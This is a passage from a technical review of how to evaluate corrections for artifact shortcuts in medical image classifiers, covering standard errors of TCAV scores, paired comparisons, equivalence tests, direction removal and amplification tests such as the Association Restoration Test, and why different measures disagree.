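All five CAVs had the same penalty weight, λ = 10⁷, chosen using the validation images, so the weight can't explain the differences between them.

If two figures are independent, the standard error of their difference is

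$$\text{SE}_{\text{diff}} = \sqrt{\text{SE}_1^2 + \text{SE}_2^2} .$$

The standard error of the difference is 0.014 for both accuracy and relevance. With the pattern CAV, accuracy on timestamped images rose by 0.41, or 29 standard errors, and artifact relevance fell by 0.36, or 25 standard errors. ΔTCAV fell by 0.04, but the standard error of that difference is 0.028, so the fall is only 1.4 standard errors and is not significant. The published figures are rounded, and the unrounded ones could give anything from 0.8 to 2.4 standard errors.

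The logistic CAV did best by ΔTCAV. Its fall of 0.07 is 2.5 standard errors, but the corrected model still misclassified 63% of the timestamped images. The difference between 0.07 for the logistic CAV and 0.10 for the pattern CAV is only 1.1 standard errors, which is too small to rank the two corrections.

### What the ± covers

A "±" can show a standard deviation, a standard error or a confidence interval, and it can reflect variation from any of the sources of chance. In *On The Variability of Concept Activation Vectors*, the error bars mostly show one standard deviation over ten repetitions. The standard error of the mean would be smaller by a factor of √10, so the same data could be reported with a ± of 0.03 or about 0.01. Schnoor and colleagues treat the trained model as fixed and the inputs and the CAV as random, so their variances leave out differences between training runs.

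Pahde and colleagues report standard errors in their table but do not say which sources of variation these include. For accuracy, the binomial formula with 2,533 test images gives 0.008 to 0.010, which matches the reported 0.01. These standard errors therefore probably reflect only the choice of test images.

The standard errors of ΔTCAV don't fit that explanation. A ΔTCAV of 0.14 measured on 2,533 images would have a standard error of 0.01, but the reported value is 0.02. For the brightness artifact in the bone-age dataset, the test set of about 1,261 images would give a standard error of 0.01, but the table has 0.00 for VGG16.

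Another way of counting fits both. A remark in the published version implies that, in convolutional layers, the researchers count the sign of the sensitivity at every position in the activation grid instead of once per image. They also define the TCAV score over images that contain the artifact. If these are the test images that received a timestamp when the dataset was made, there are very few, because only 1% of melanoma images received one. Four images with 14 × 14 positions each would give 784 signs and a standard error of 0.017, which rounds to 0.02.

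The vision transformer results in the published version support this guess. This model has one sensitivity per image, and its six ΔTCAV values for the timestamp are 0.25 five times and 0.50 once. With four images, ΔTCAV would have to be 0, 0.25 or 0.50.

This reconstruction is based on the numbers, and the paper does not confirm it. If it is right, the standard error of 0.02 is much too small, because positions in the same image share a lesion and a timestamp and are far from independent. Suppose the shares of positive positions in the four images are 0.90, 0.70, 0.60 and 0.36. The TCAV score is their mean, 0.64, with a standard error of 0.11 across the four images. A change of 0.04 in ΔTCAV would then be no evidence of a real difference. Counting each image once, on the full artifact-inserted test set, would avoid the problem.

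The published version also marks some results as significant by a z-test at the 0.05 level. The logistic CAV's ΔTCAV of 0.07 is marked and the pattern CAV's 0.10 is not, but the caption doesn't name the model each value is compared with. A test that treated neighbouring positions as independent would find significant differences too often.

### More images cannot replace more runs

All test images go through the same corrected network. If that run happened to turn out well, it turned out well for every image. In a simple model where runs and images contribute separately,

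$$\text{SE}^2 = \frac{\sigma_{\text{run}}^2}{R} + \frac{\sigma_{\text{image}}^2}{n},$$

where *R* is the number of runs, all tested on the same *n* images. Suppose results vary between runs with a standard deviation of 0.05, and the test images contribute a standard error of 0.01.

| Design | Standard error |
|---|---|
| 1 run, 2,500 images | 0.051 |
| 1 run, 250,000 images | 0.050 |
| 5 runs, 2,500 images | 0.024 |

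Using a hundred times as many images barely reduces the standard error, while four more runs halve it. The right standard error depends on the claim. A hospital that wants to know about the one model it will use can ignore other runs and use the error from the test images. Someone who claims that RR-ClArC works better with pattern CAVs than with filter CAVs needs several runs of each.

The two versions of *Navigating Neural Space* show how much can change when researchers redo a correction. These are the accuracies of EfficientNet-B0 on artifact-inserted images:

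| Artifact | Model | Preprint | Published version |
|---|---|---|---|
| Brightness | uncorrected | 0.46 | 0.46 |
| Brightness | best filter CAV | 0.50 | 0.75 |
| Brightness | pattern CAV | 0.61 | 0.75 |
| Timestamp | uncorrected | 0.55 | 0.55 |
| Timestamp | best filter CAV | 0.55 | 0.67 |
| Timestamp | pattern CAV | 0.61 | 0.72 |

In the preprint, the pattern CAV's lead for brightness is 0.11, or almost eight standard errors. In the published version, it is zero. The ΔTCAV for the timestamp after correction with the pattern CAV is 0.38 in the preprint and 0.05 in the published version. These differences probably come mainly from changed settings rather than chance. The preprint corrects this network after its last convolutional layer, while the published version corrects it after one of the last three. The standard error of ±0.01 therefore greatly understates the uncertainty about the method.

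The VGG16 result for the timestamp is more secure because the pattern CAV's accuracy is 0.32 higher than the best filter CAV's. With one run of each, the standard deviation of accuracy between runs would have to be above 0.11 for this difference to be less than two standard errors.

### Comparing both models on the same images

Treating the two models' results as independent is usually too cautious, because both models see the same images and tend to make mistakes on the same difficult ones. The general formula subtracts this shared part:

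$$\text{SE}_{\text{diff}} = \sqrt{\text{SE}_1^2 + \text{SE}_2^2 - 2\rho\,\text{SE}_1\text{SE}_2},$$

where ρ is the correlation between the two models' results across images. In practice, it's easier to compute the difference for each image and treat the differences as the data.

For accuracy, only the images on which the models disagree contribute to the difference. Let *b* be the number that only the corrected model gets right and *c* the number that only the uncorrected model gets right. Then

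$$\text{difference} = \frac{b-c}{n}, \qquad \text{SE}_{\text{diff}} = \frac{1}{n}\sqrt{\,b + c - \frac{(b-c)^2}{n}} .$$

With the pattern CAV, VGG16's accuracy on clean images fell from 0.82 to 0.80. If the two accuracies are treated as independent, this drop is 1.4 standard errors and could be due to chance. But suppose the corrected model newly misclassified 101 of the 2,533 images and newly got 51 right. The difference is then −0.020 with a standard error of 0.005, or four standard errors, which is very unlikely to be due to chance. Readers cannot do this calculation because the published tables omit these two counts, *b* and *c*.

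Pairing can also change the result for ΔTCAV. The standard error of the difference between 0.14 and 0.10 falls from 0.028 to 0.020 if ρ = 0.5, and to 0.013 if ρ = 0.8. The drop of 0.04 is then 2.0 or 3.2 standard errors, respectively. If the correlation is negative, the standard error rises.

Comparing the raw TCAV scores matters even more, because ΔTCAV doesn't show whether the score crossed 0.5. If the score went from 0.64 to 0.40, ΔTCAV fell by only 0.04, but the score itself fell by 0.24, which is more than eight standard errors, assuming the reported standard errors are accurate.

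A bootstrap can estimate the standard errors of both scores and of their difference if each drawn image keeps its results from both the uncorrected and corrected models. Researchers then compute both scores and their difference in every repetition. With several training runs, they should compare each corrected model with the uncorrected model it came from and calculate the standard error from the spread of these differences.

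### Why ΔTCAV is too high on average

ΔTCAV is an absolute value, so errors in either direction raise it when the true score is 0.5. Suppose each of *n* independent images has a positive sensitivity with probability 0.5. The TCAV score then has a mean of 0.5 and a standard deviation of

$$\sigma = \sqrt{\frac{0.5 \times 0.5}{n}} = \frac{1}{2\sqrt{n}} .$$

For a normally distributed error with mean 0 and standard deviation σ, the average absolute value is

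$$2\int_0^\infty \frac{z}{\sigma\sqrt{2\pi}}\, e^{-z^2/2\sigma^2}\, dz = \sigma\sqrt{\frac{2}{\pi}} \approx 0.80\,\sigma ,$$

so the expected ΔTCAV is about $0.40/\sqrt{n}$. With 100 images, σ is 0.05 and the expected ΔTCAV is 0.04, even though the true value is 0. With 25 images it is 0.08, and with 2,500 it is 0.008.

The bias almost disappears when the true score is far from 0.5, because errors rarely move the measured score across 0.5. With 100 images, a true distance from 0.5 of 0.05 gives an average ΔTCAV of 0.058, and a true distance of 0.10 gives 0.101. The bias therefore affects successful corrections most. If a correction reduces the true distance from 0.10 to 0, the measured ΔTCAV falls on average from 0.10 to 0.04, so 40% of the effect appears to remain.

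Averaging ΔTCAV over many artifacts or classes doesn't remove the bias, since every value is biased in the same direction. The bias also makes a test of ΔTCAV against 0 meaningless. In the main text of the published version, Pahde and colleagues describe their significance test on FunnyBirds as comparing ΔTCAV with a baseline of 0. If the test was run as described, almost any concept would pass with 500 refitted CAVs, because the average of 500 absolute values would be above 0. Their appendix describes a test of the TCAV score against 0.5, which avoids this particular problem.

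The simplest solution is to report the TCAV score itself with a confidence interval. When researchers need to average distances, they can estimate the squared distance without bias:

$$(\text{TCAV} - 0.5)^2 - \frac{\text{TCAV}\,(1-\text{TCAV})}{n-1} .$$

For a score of 0.54 on 100 images, this is 0.0016 − 0.0025 = −0.0009. A negative estimate means the observed distance is smaller than chance alone would typically produce. Negative estimates should go into the average unchanged, because replacing them with 0 would bring the bias back.

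### Showing that the remaining reliance is small

A TCAV score that doesn't differ significantly from 0.5 may only reflect a weak test, so it doesn't show that the reliance is gone.

An equivalence test requires evidence that the true score is close to 0.5. Researchers first choose a margin, the largest distance from 0.5 that they would consider negligible. The null hypothesis is that the true score lies outside this margin. With a margin of 0.05, they run two one-sided tests, one of whether the score is above 0.45 and one of whether it is below 0.55, and reject the null hypothesis only if both are significant at the 5% level. This is the same as checking that the whole 90% confidence interval, the estimated score ± 1.645 standard errors, lies between 0.45 and 0.55.

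For example, a score of 0.53 with a standard error of 0.02 is 1.5 standard errors from 0.5, so the ordinary test finds no significant difference (p = 0.13). The 90% interval, 0.497 to 0.563, includes 0.5 but also extends past the upper limit of 0.55. The result is inconclusive because the data are compatible both with no influence and with more influence than the researchers said they would accept.

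| TCAV score | 90% interval | Significantly different from 0.5? | Within the margin? |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.53 ± 0.02 | 0.497–0.563 | no | not shown |
| 0.51 ± 0.02 | 0.477–0.543 | no | yes |
| 0.53 ± 0.01 | 0.514–0.546 | yes | yes |
| 0.60 ± 0.02 | 0.567–0.633 | yes | no |

The difference in the third row is statistically significant but negligible in size, which is a good reason to look at the interval as well as the p-value.

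A score measured on fewer than 271 independent images cannot pass, because even a score of exactly 0.5 passes only if its standard error is below 0.030. Researchers need about 860 images for an 80% chance of passing when the true score is 0.5.

If the reported standard errors are accurate, neither of the two best VGG16 corrections passes with this margin. The 90% interval for the logistic CAV's distance from 0.5 is 0.04 to 0.10, which extends beyond the margin of 0.05. The interval for the pattern CAV is 0.07 to 0.13, which lies entirely above the margin.

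### Choosing the margin

A margin of 0.05 around a TCAV score of 0.5 is arbitrary, because the score ignores the size of each sensitivity. A score of 0.55 could go with a harmless influence or a serious one. A margin is easier to justify when it applies to an outcome that affects patients. For example, dermatologists might accept a timestamp that turns at most 1 in 100 benign lesions into a false alarm. If the timestamp causes no false alarms in 300 independent images, the upper confidence limit on that rate is about 1%, which just meets the margin.

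The margin can also be a share of the original effect. After correction with the pattern CAV, about 20% of the timestamp's original effect on VGG16's accuracy remains (0.11 of 0.54), with a 90% interval of roughly 17% to 24% if only the test images vary. The correction would pass with a margin of 25% and fail with one of 10%. Relative margins are lenient when the original effect is large, since even 10% of 0.54 is more than five percentage points of accuracy.

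For measures without a natural scale, such as TCAV scores and artifact relevance, networks trained without the artifact can provide a margin. If ten such networks have TCAV scores between 0.46 and 0.54, it makes little sense to require a corrected network to be within 0.01 of 0.5. The scores should come from a large test set, because with few images they would spread out by chance and make the margin too wide.

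Whichever method they use, researchers should choose the margin before they see the results. They can set a margin for each measure and require the corrected model to pass every test. Each test can then keep its 5% level without a Bonferroni correction, because a model that is truly outside one of the margins has at most a 5% chance of passing that test, and so at most a 5% chance of passing them all.

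### Tuning and fresh data

For RR-ClArC, Pahde and colleagues chose the penalty weight λ from ten values between 10⁵ and 5 × 10⁹. Because they chose the value by its result on the validation images, that result overstates its performance on average. If ten settings are equally good and their measured accuracies have independent errors with a standard deviation of 0.01, the best one will look about 0.015 better than it is, on average.

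Tuning is even more of a problem for equivalence tests. Suppose every setting leaves a true TCAV score of 0.55, right on the limit, and the standard error is 0.02. Each setting then has a 5% chance of wrongly passing. If researchers try ten settings and report one that passes, the chance of a false pass rises to 40% when the results are independent. Results on the same images are correlated, so the real chance would be lower, but probably still well above 5%.

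The remedy is to fix λ, the layer, the type of CAV and the margin, then run the final test once on images that were not used to make any of these choices. The choice of layer is easy to overlook. Pahde and colleagues plot accuracy on the artifact-inserted test set for corrections at each of VGG16's 13 convolutional layers, and anyone who used this plot to choose a layer would need new images for the final test.

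Using fresh images does not capture the random variation from tuning λ. For ResNet18 and the timestamp, the chosen λ was 10⁶ for the lasso CAV and 5 × 10⁹ for the logistic, SVM and pattern CAVs. Different validation images might have led to a different λ for any of these CAVs. A standard error for the whole procedure therefore requires choosing λ again in each repetition, with a separate split into training and validation images.

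If the corrected model fails the final test, the researchers will probably want to adjust λ and try again. The test images then become validation images, so the next final test needs new ones. With a dataset as small as ISIC2019, it makes sense to set aside two or three separate test sets at the start, each large enough for the chosen margin.

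## Removing or amplifying the artifact's direction to see whether it is used

A relevance map divides up an output that the network has already computed, and a concept sensitivity describes the effect of a tiny change in the activations. Researchers can also make larger changes. They can remove the artifact's direction from the activations and measure how the head's output changes, or amplify what a correction has left of it and see whether the old errors return. They usually train a probe first to check that the activations contain some trace of the artifact, since otherwise there is nothing to remove or amplify.

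### The three tests on a small linear example

Suppose a layer has two activations, *t* for the timestamp and *l* for signs of melanoma in the lesion, and the model predicts melanoma when the output is above 0. A benign lesion has *l* = −1.5. Consider three models:

- In the uncorrected model, the output is *t* + *l*, and a timestamp raises *t* from 0 to 3.
- One correction changes the head, so that the output is *l* alone. A timestamp still raises *t* from 0 to 3.
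- Another correction weakens the signal. The output is still *t* + *l*, but a timestamp raises *t* only from 0 to 1.

Removing the direction sets *t* to 0, its value in clean images. Amplifying it triples each image's distance from the average *t*. If half of the benign images have timestamps, the average in the third model is 0.5, so amplification moves a timestamped image from *t* = 1 to 0.5 + 3 × 0.5 = 2.

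| Output for the benign lesion | Clean | Timestamp | Timestamp, removed | Timestamp, amplified |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Uncorrected | −1.5 | 1.5 | −1.5 | 4.5 |
| Head ignores the timestamp | −1.5 | −1.5 | −1.5 | −1.5 |
| Signal weakened | −1.5 | −0.5 | −1.5 | 0.5 |

A probe can decode the timestamp perfectly in all three models. The second model doesn't use it, so removing or amplifying its direction has no effect. In the third, the timestamp no longer changes the prediction, but amplifying its direction brings back the false melanoma prediction.

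The timestamp is "unused" in the third model only in that no prediction depends on it. It still raises the output by 1, which the mean paired change would show. With a linear head, amplifying the artifact's true direction can only multiply an existing effect.

### What a probe can still read

In *Association Restoration Test*, Lu and Ji (2026) trained probes on ResNet50 networks for three datasets in which an attribute tends to accompany the class. In Waterbirds, land birds mostly appear against land and water birds against water. In CelebA, the class is blond or non-blond hair and the attribute is gender. In SpuCoDogs, small dogs are mostly indoors and big dogs outdoors. They trained the probes to predict the attribute within each class, because a probe trained on all the images together could do well just by recognising the class.

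A linear probe on the uncorrected networks predicted the attribute correctly 85.0% of the time on Waterbirds, 77.6% on CelebA and 95.1% on SpuCoDogs. The averages over seven corrections were 84.6%, 77.4% and 95.2%, so the corrections removed almost none of the information the probe could use. This is a poor result for the four corrections designed to make the attribute hard to predict within each class. Another of the seven, DFR, could not have changed the probe's accuracy because it retrains only the last layer, which leaves the probe's input activations the same.

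### Removing the direction

*Amnesic Probing* (2020) introduced a removal test for language models, which Dobrzeniecka, Fokkens and Sommerauer (2025), in *Improving Causal Interventions in Amnesic Probing with Mean Projection or LEACE*, set out in steps:

1. Train a probe to check that the activations contain the property.
2. Remove the property and measure how far the model's performance falls.
3. Remove the same number of random directions instead, and check that performance falls less.
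4. Supply the removed property as explicit labels, and check that performance recovers.

One study compared three ways of removing grammatical properties from BERT, a language model. INLP trains a linear classifier for the property, projects out the classifier's direction, and repeats. Mean projection removes one direction per category, the difference between that category's mean and the mean of everything else. LEACE also removes few directions, and is proven to leave no linear information about the property. Before any removal, BERT predicted 94% of words correctly. Each table cell gives its accuracy after removing the property, then after removing the same number of random directions.

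| Property removed | INLP | Mean projection | LEACE |
|---|---|---|---|
| Grammatical relation | 9%, 5% | 79%, 94% | 87%, 94% |
| Detailed part of speech | 15%, 5% | 65%, 94% | 71%, 94% |
| Broad part of speech | 73%, 90% | 87%, 94% | 90%, 94% |

INLP removed 779 directions to erase grammatical relations from BERT, which caused a large drop in performance. Removing 779 random directions did even more damage, so that drop is weak evidence that BERT depends on grammatical relations. Mean projection caused a smaller drop, but it is much better evidence because the method removed only 41 directions, and removing about that many at random had hardly any effect.

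The expected result is different for an artifact, because the artifact misleads the model. Removing the timestamp's direction should lower the melanoma output on timestamped images and leave it unchanged on clean images. With only two categories, mean projection removes the same direction as P-ClArC with a pattern CAV, so P-ClArC can also serve as a removal test.

In practice, removing an artifact's direction often also changes predictions on clean images, which don't contain the artifact. Bareeva and colleagues used P-ClArC to remove the directions of band-aids, skin markers and reflections from networks trained on ISIC2019. Accuracy on clean images fell from 83.3% to 61.0% in ResNet18 and from 85.3% to 51.5% in EfficientNet-B0. Clean images with pale skin or white patches scored high along the reflection direction, so removing that direction probably also removed valid information about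 the skin.

Kumar, Tan and Sharma (2022), in *Probing Classifiers are Unreliable for Concept Removal and Detection*, show that this can happen even under ideal conditions. Suppose the artifact has its own activations, which are enough to detect it perfectly. A classifier trained to find the widest gap between examples with and without the artifact will still use the valid features if they help separate the examples nearest the boundary. This tilts the classifier's direction, so removing that direction mixes the artifact into the valid features.

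The second model in the linear example shows the effect. Its output is *l*, so it ignores timestamps. If the estimated direction is (0.8, 0.6) instead of (1, 0), projecting it out changes the output to

$$l - 0.6\,(0.8\,t + 0.6\,l) = 0.64\,l - 0.48\,t .$$

A melanoma with *l* = 1 now has an output of 0.64 without a timestamp and −0.80 with one. Removing the direction has made the model use timestamps as evidence against melanoma. Someone who saw only that the output changed would wrongly conclude that the original model relied on timestamps.

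One remedy is to protect the valid information. *Preserving Task-Relevant Information Under Linear Concept Removal* (2025) presents SPLICE, which removes all linear information about a concept while keeping the covariance between the activations and the task label. SPLICE tended to preserve accuracy better than earlier methods when the concept and the task were strongly correlated, as artifacts and tasks usually are.

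An unchanged output isn't conclusive either. As *Understanding AI from the Inside* (2026) points out, the model may have a redundant copy of the information or another route to the same behaviour. If a timestamp raises two activations equally and the head takes the larger one, removing the signal from either activation alone doesn't change the output.

The result also depends on whether anything is retrained after the removal. *How Reliable are Causal Probing Interventions?* (2024) distinguishes removing information to explain a frozen model from removing it to keep it from future classifiers. To find out whether an existing skin classifier uses timestamps, researchers should keep its head frozen. A retrained head could learn to use traces that the original ignored, or to do without information that the original needed.

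### Scoring removal in language models

Researchers can also remove a concept with a sparse autoencoder (SAE), which approximates a layer's activations as a combination of a few features, called latents, chosen from many thousands. If some latents represent the concept, researchers can set them to zero.

Karvonen, Rager and colleagues (2025), in *SAEBench*, score this with a measure called Spurious Correlation Removal (SCR). One of their datasets contains short biographies labelled by profession and gender. They train a linear classifier to tell professors from nurses, using only male professors and female nurses, so it learns gender as well as profession. A second probe, trained to detect gender, identifies the *n* latents that contribute most to it. The researchers set these latents to zero and test the first classifier on biographies with all four combinations of profession and gender:

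$$\text{SCR} = \frac{A_{\text{removed}} - A_{\text{biased}}}{A_{\text{best}} - A_{\text{biased}}} .$$

The three accuracies are those of the biased classifier after removal (for example, 0.74), the same classifier before removal (0.65), and a classifier trained directly on the intended task (0.95). With these values, the removal has recovered 0.09/0.30, or 30%, of the lost accuracy.

Chanin (2026), in *Are Sparse Autoencoder Benchmarks Reliable?*, computed SCR five times for one SAE with about 65,000 latents, changing only the random seed. Setting 10 latents to zero gave a mean score of 0.174 with a standard deviation of 0.008, and setting 500 to zero gave 0.351 with a standard deviation of 0.022. Two SAEs, each scored once, would therefore have to differ by about 0.03 with 10 latents set to zero, or about 0.09 with 500, for the difference to be distinguishable from variation between seeds.

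A test on synthetic data, where the true features are known, gave stronger evidence against SCR. With 10 latents, a perfect SAE scored lower than 11 of 35 trained ones. With 500, better SAEs tended to score worse (rank correlation −0.64). Chanin recommends against using SCR to evaluate SAEs. SCR would also be a poor measure of a classifier's reliance on gender, because a low score may mean only that the SAE spreads gender over many latents.

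The formula is still useful without the SAE. If we take the uncorrected model's accuracy on clean images as the best possible, the formula gives 0.41/0.54, or 76%, for the VGG16 corrected with RR-ClArC and a pattern CAV.

### The Association Restoration Test

Lu and Ji designed the Association Restoration Test (ART) to find associations that a correction has suppressed but not disconnected from the head. The test works on the last activations before the head and has three stages.

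The first stage finds a direction for the attribute within each class *c*:

$$\tilde a_i = (I - \rho P)\,\big(a(x_i) - \mu_c\big), \qquad h_c \propto \operatorname*{mean}_{\text{with}} \tilde a_i - \operatorname*{mean}_{\text{without}} \tilde a_i .$$

Here $\mu_c$ is the mean activation of the class, and *P* projects onto the directions that separate the class means. The default, ρ = 0.5, removes half of the component along those directions, so $h_c$ reflects the attribute more and the class less. The result is a pattern CAV for one class, scaled to length 1.

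The second stage discards unreliable directions. It keeps $h_c$ only if each group has at least 20 images and the two groups' means along $h_c$ are more than half a standard deviation apart.

The third stage amplifies the attribute and passes the result to the original head:

$$a'(x) = a(x) + \beta\, h_c h_c^{\top}\big(a(x) - \mu_c\big).$$

With the default β = 2, each image ends up three times as far from its class mean along $h_c$ as it was. With β = −1, the same formula would remove the direction, much as P-ClArC does. The image's true class determines which direction to use. When Lu and Ji used the predicted class instead, the effects were smaller but still substantial.

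They report two measures before and after amplification. Worst-group accuracy is the accuracy on the combination of class and attribute where the model does worst. The conflict shortcut rate uses only images whose attribute points to the wrong class, such as land birds over water. It is the share of these images that the model assigns to that wrong class.

The table shows worst-group accuracy before and after amplification, averaged over five training runs. Balanced retraining trains the model from scratch on groups of equal size. GroupDRO trains the model to do well on its worst group. A-NegGrad+ and A-SSD are adapted from methods for making a model forget part of its training data.

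| Model | Waterbirds | CelebA | SpuCoDogs |
|---|---|---|---|
| Uncorrected | 11.8 → 4.5 | 36.7 → 13.9 | 33.4 → 2.0 |
| Balanced retraining | 50.3 → 47.3 | 80.6 → 77.9 | 77.4 → 75.2 |
| GroupDRO | 64.0 → 55.3 | 82.6 → 58.9 | 85.6 → 74.8 |
| DFR | 81.3 → 72.1 | 81.7 → 57.2 | 86.0 → 74.6 |
| A-NegGrad+ | 38.9 → 10.7 | 81.8 → 46.1 | 70.6 → 34.4 |
| A-SSD | 36.8 → 16.7 | 81.1 → 33.3 | 64.6 → 43.6 |

On CelebA, all five corrections look about equally good before amplification, but afterwards their worst-group accuracy ranges from 33.3% to 77.9%. Only balanced retraining is stable on all three datasets.

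The size of the drop can mislead, because accuracy cannot fall below zero. The uncorrected model loses only 7.3 points on Waterbirds, fewer than DFR, because its accuracy starts at only 11.8%. Lu and Ji treat a drop of more than 15 points as a substantial restoration effect, and a smaller drop for a readable attribute as a sign that the head is decoupled from it. By that guide, the uncorrected Waterbirds model would count as decoupled, even though its conflict shortcut rate rises from 53.2% to 89.1%.

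Some of the published figures also contradict each other. With two classes, every error on a conflicting image counts towards the conflict shortcut rate, so the rate cannot exceed 100% minus the worst-group accuracy. For DFR on Waterbirds after amplification, the figures imply a rate of 55.4% and a worst-group accuracy of 72.1%, so at least one must be wrong. The contrast between balanced retraining and the two forgetting methods doesn't depend on these figures.

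### What the amplification responds to

Lu and Ji also amplified random directions, which lowered worst-group accuracy by 0.1 points or less on average. This control is weaker than it seems because the layer has 2,048 activations, and an image usually lies very close to its class mean along any random direction. Tripling that distance therefore leaves the activations almost unchanged. A harder test would use random steps as long as the steps along the artifact's direction.

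Amplifying the direction that separates the classes is more informative. On Waterbirds, this lowered worst-group accuracy by 18.0 points on average, slightly more than the 16.5 points for ART's direction. But it raised the conflict shortcut rate by only 2.5 points, compared with 35.5 for ART's direction. A drop in accuracy can therefore come from general disruption, so a rise in errors that follow the attribute is better evidence that the model uses the artifact.

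The size of the drop depends heavily on ρ. On CelebA, the average drop was 38.7 points with the class component left in (ρ = 0) and 1.9 with it completely removed (ρ = 1), so nearly all of the effect depends on the overlap between the gender direction and the hair-colour direction. Amplification may partly be distorting valid information about hair, or the overlap may be the shortcut itself, since a head trained to separate the classes would respond mainly to directions that separate them. The experiment can't distinguish these explanations.

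In the timestamp experiment, Lu and Ji added date stamps more often to melanoma images than to other ISIC2019 training images, then tested every image with and without a stamp. Amplification lowered worst-group accuracy by 31.8 points for DFR and 17.9 points for A-SSD. With GroupDRO and A-NegGrad+, it mainly caused more stamped images to be misclassified as melanoma. Results for balanced retraining again changed little.

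Since ART's head is linear, amplification changes a class output with weights *w* by exactly

$$\beta\,(w^{\top} h_c)\; h_c^{\top}\big(a(x)-\mu_c\big).$$

Amplification does not change the concept sensitivity $w^{\top}h_c$, so a large effect means that the head already responds to this direction, but too weakly to change many predictions at the attribute's normal strength. This sensitivity matters to a hospital if future timestamps might be bolder, or if further training might strengthen the signal.

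A small effect doesn't prove that the association is gone. Lu and Ji note that a nonlinear change might still bring it back. They retrained the head of A-NegGrad+ on a mixture of ordinary and amplified activations. On SpuCoDogs, this raised worst-group accuracy after amplification from 34.4% to 74.8%, but on CelebA it lowered accuracy without amplification from 81.8% to 50.6%. After such training, ART is no longer an independent check, because the head has been trained on the kind of amplified activations that ART uses.

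### Activations that no image produces

If the activations of a class are roughly normally distributed along $h_c$, about 32% of images lie more than one standard deviation from the mean. Tripling their distance from the mean puts them all beyond three standard deviations, where only 0.3% of images naturally lie. Grant, Han and colleagues (2025), in *Addressing divergent representations from causal interventions on neural networks*, found that several common interventions produce unnatural activations. They consider this harmless if later layers ignore the difference, but not if it activates a pathway that the network does not normally use.

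Such a pathway requires a nonlinear head. Suppose the output is *l* + max(*t* − 4, 0) and a timestamp raises *t* from 0 to 3. The benign lesion has an output of −1.5 with or without the timestamp. Amplification raises *t* to 6 and the output to 0.5, so the lesion is misclassified as melanoma. If no real timestamp raises *t* above 4, the model doesn't rely on timestamps in any real image, and the error occurs only because of the amplification.

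Liu and Chen (2026), in *Right Answer, Wrong Mechanism*, planted pathways like this in four language models. Measuring the distance between the changed activations and natural ones did not help detect when the pathways were used. On a task about gendered pronouns, two such distances had AUROCs of 0.21 to 0.46, worse than guessing. It worked better to restrict every later neuron to its range on natural inputs with the same prediction, and measure how much of the effect disappeared. In the example above, max(*t* − 4, 0) is always 0 on real images, so the restriction would remove the false melanoma prediction.

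This check had an AUROC of at least 0.82 when the planted pathway pushed individual neurons out of their usual ranges, but it was unreliable when only the combination of values was unusual. In unmodified GPT-2 and Pythia models, at most 0.8% of successful interventions depended on neurons outside their normal ranges. In Qwen2.5-7B, the figure was about 30% for one kind of intervention on one task, so the danger can arise in practice.

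A simpler check, using paired images, starts by replacing all the activations of a clean image with those of its timestamped partner to measure the timestamp's natural effect. If changing one direction by the amount observed in the pair has a much larger effect, that direction may be activating something the timestamp normally doesn't. *Whose Effect Is It?* (2026) cites a case in a language model where changing one direction reduced the measured output by 46.7%, while the figure for replacing the whole layer's activations was −8%. It also notes a reply that such effects can still be meaningful.

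The amplification strength β should also come from real images. Researchers could insert the largest and boldest timestamps the hospital might encounter, measure how far these move the activations along $h_c$, and choose β to match. On CelebA, the average drop in worst-group accuracy was 4.2 points with β = 0.25 and 32.2 points with β = 2, so an arbitrary choice of β can largely determine whether a correction appears to have failed.

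## What it means when the measures disagree

A correction can look successful by one measure and useless by another. In *Ensuring Medical AI Safety*, Pahde and colleagues report results for RRR, RR-ClArC and P-ClArC on ten networks, and the measures often conflict. The tables give no standard errors, so differences of a few hundredths may be due to chance, but several of the conflicts are far too large for chance to explain.

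### Zero sensitivity, almost the same errors

The measures disagree most clearly in the vision transformers. RR-ClArC reduced concept sensitivity to 0.00 for all three artifacts, but the networks still misclassified most of the images with an inserted artifact. The two possible explanations are saturation along the CAV and an effect of the artifact through directions outside it.

The P-ClArC results help to decide between these explanations. P-ClArC removes all variation along the CAV, however far the artifact moves the activations, so saturation along the CAV can't explain a failure. These are the accuracies on artifact-inserted images:

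| Artifact | Uncorrected | RR-ClArC | P-ClArC |
|---|---|---|---|
| Microscope circle | 0.27 | 0.31 | 0.30 |
| Timestamp | 0.42 | 0.42 | 0.43 |
| Brightness | 0.25 | 0.31 | 0.32 |

The two corrections agree to within 0.01, as they would if the head were linear. Suppose its weights for a class are *w*, and RR-ClArC changes only their component along *h*, leaving $w_\perp = w - (w^\top h)h$. With P-ClArC, the output is

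$$w^\top\big(a - hh^\top(a-z)\big) = w_\perp^\top a + (w^\top h)(h^\top z),$$

which differs from $w_\perp^\top a$ only by a constant. Accuracy on clean images also stayed the same to two decimal places with both corrections. The CAV therefore seems to be a minor route to the output, for the artifact and for everything else.

To see how the artifact can get past the correction, split the paired reference direction *d* into a part along *h* and a remainder $d_\perp$. For small changes,

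$$\tilde f(a+d) - \tilde f(a) \approx (\nabla_a \tilde f \cdot h)(h^\top d) + \nabla_a \tilde f \cdot d_\perp .$$

RR-ClArC removes only the model's sensitivity along *h*, $\nabla_a \tilde f \cdot h$. Suppose *h* = (1, 0), the artifact moves the activations by (3, 4), and the head's weights are (1, 1), so the artifact raises the output by 7. Reducing the first weight to 0 makes the sensitivity zero but leaves an effect of 4. Fine-tuning can undo this improvement, because the artifact still predicts the class in the training images and a larger second weight therefore lowers the classification loss. A second weight of 1.75 restores the full effect of 7.

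The cosine similarity between *h* and *d* is 0.6 in this example. Even with a similarity of 0.9, the part of *d* perpendicular to *h* is 44% as long as *d*. Detecting an artifact accurately doesn't guarantee a good direction. SVMs fitted at the end of these transformers detected the three artifacts with AUROCs of 0.97 to 1.00.

This diagnosis is likely but unproven. Measuring $\nabla_a \tilde f \cdot d_\perp$ in the corrected transformers would test it directly.

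### When the training loss is also the test

RR-ClArC trains the network to minimise $(\nabla_a \tilde f \cdot h)^2$, and the usual test then measures $\nabla_a \tilde f \cdot h$ again. Dreyer and colleagues attribute their TCAV scores near 0.5 to this penalty, and they are probably right. But the penalty pushes the sensitivity towards zero whether or not the correction succeeds, so the scores are weak evidence that it worked.

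In the medical results for the microscope circle, RR-ClArC gave ResNet50 a ΔTCAV of 0.00 and raised its accuracy from 0.28 to 0.76 on images with the artifact inserted. The vision transformer also reached a ΔTCAV of 0.00, but its accuracy on those images was 0.31. A high ΔTCAV after RR-ClArC would still be useful, because it would show that the penalty had failed to reduce the sensitivity it targets.

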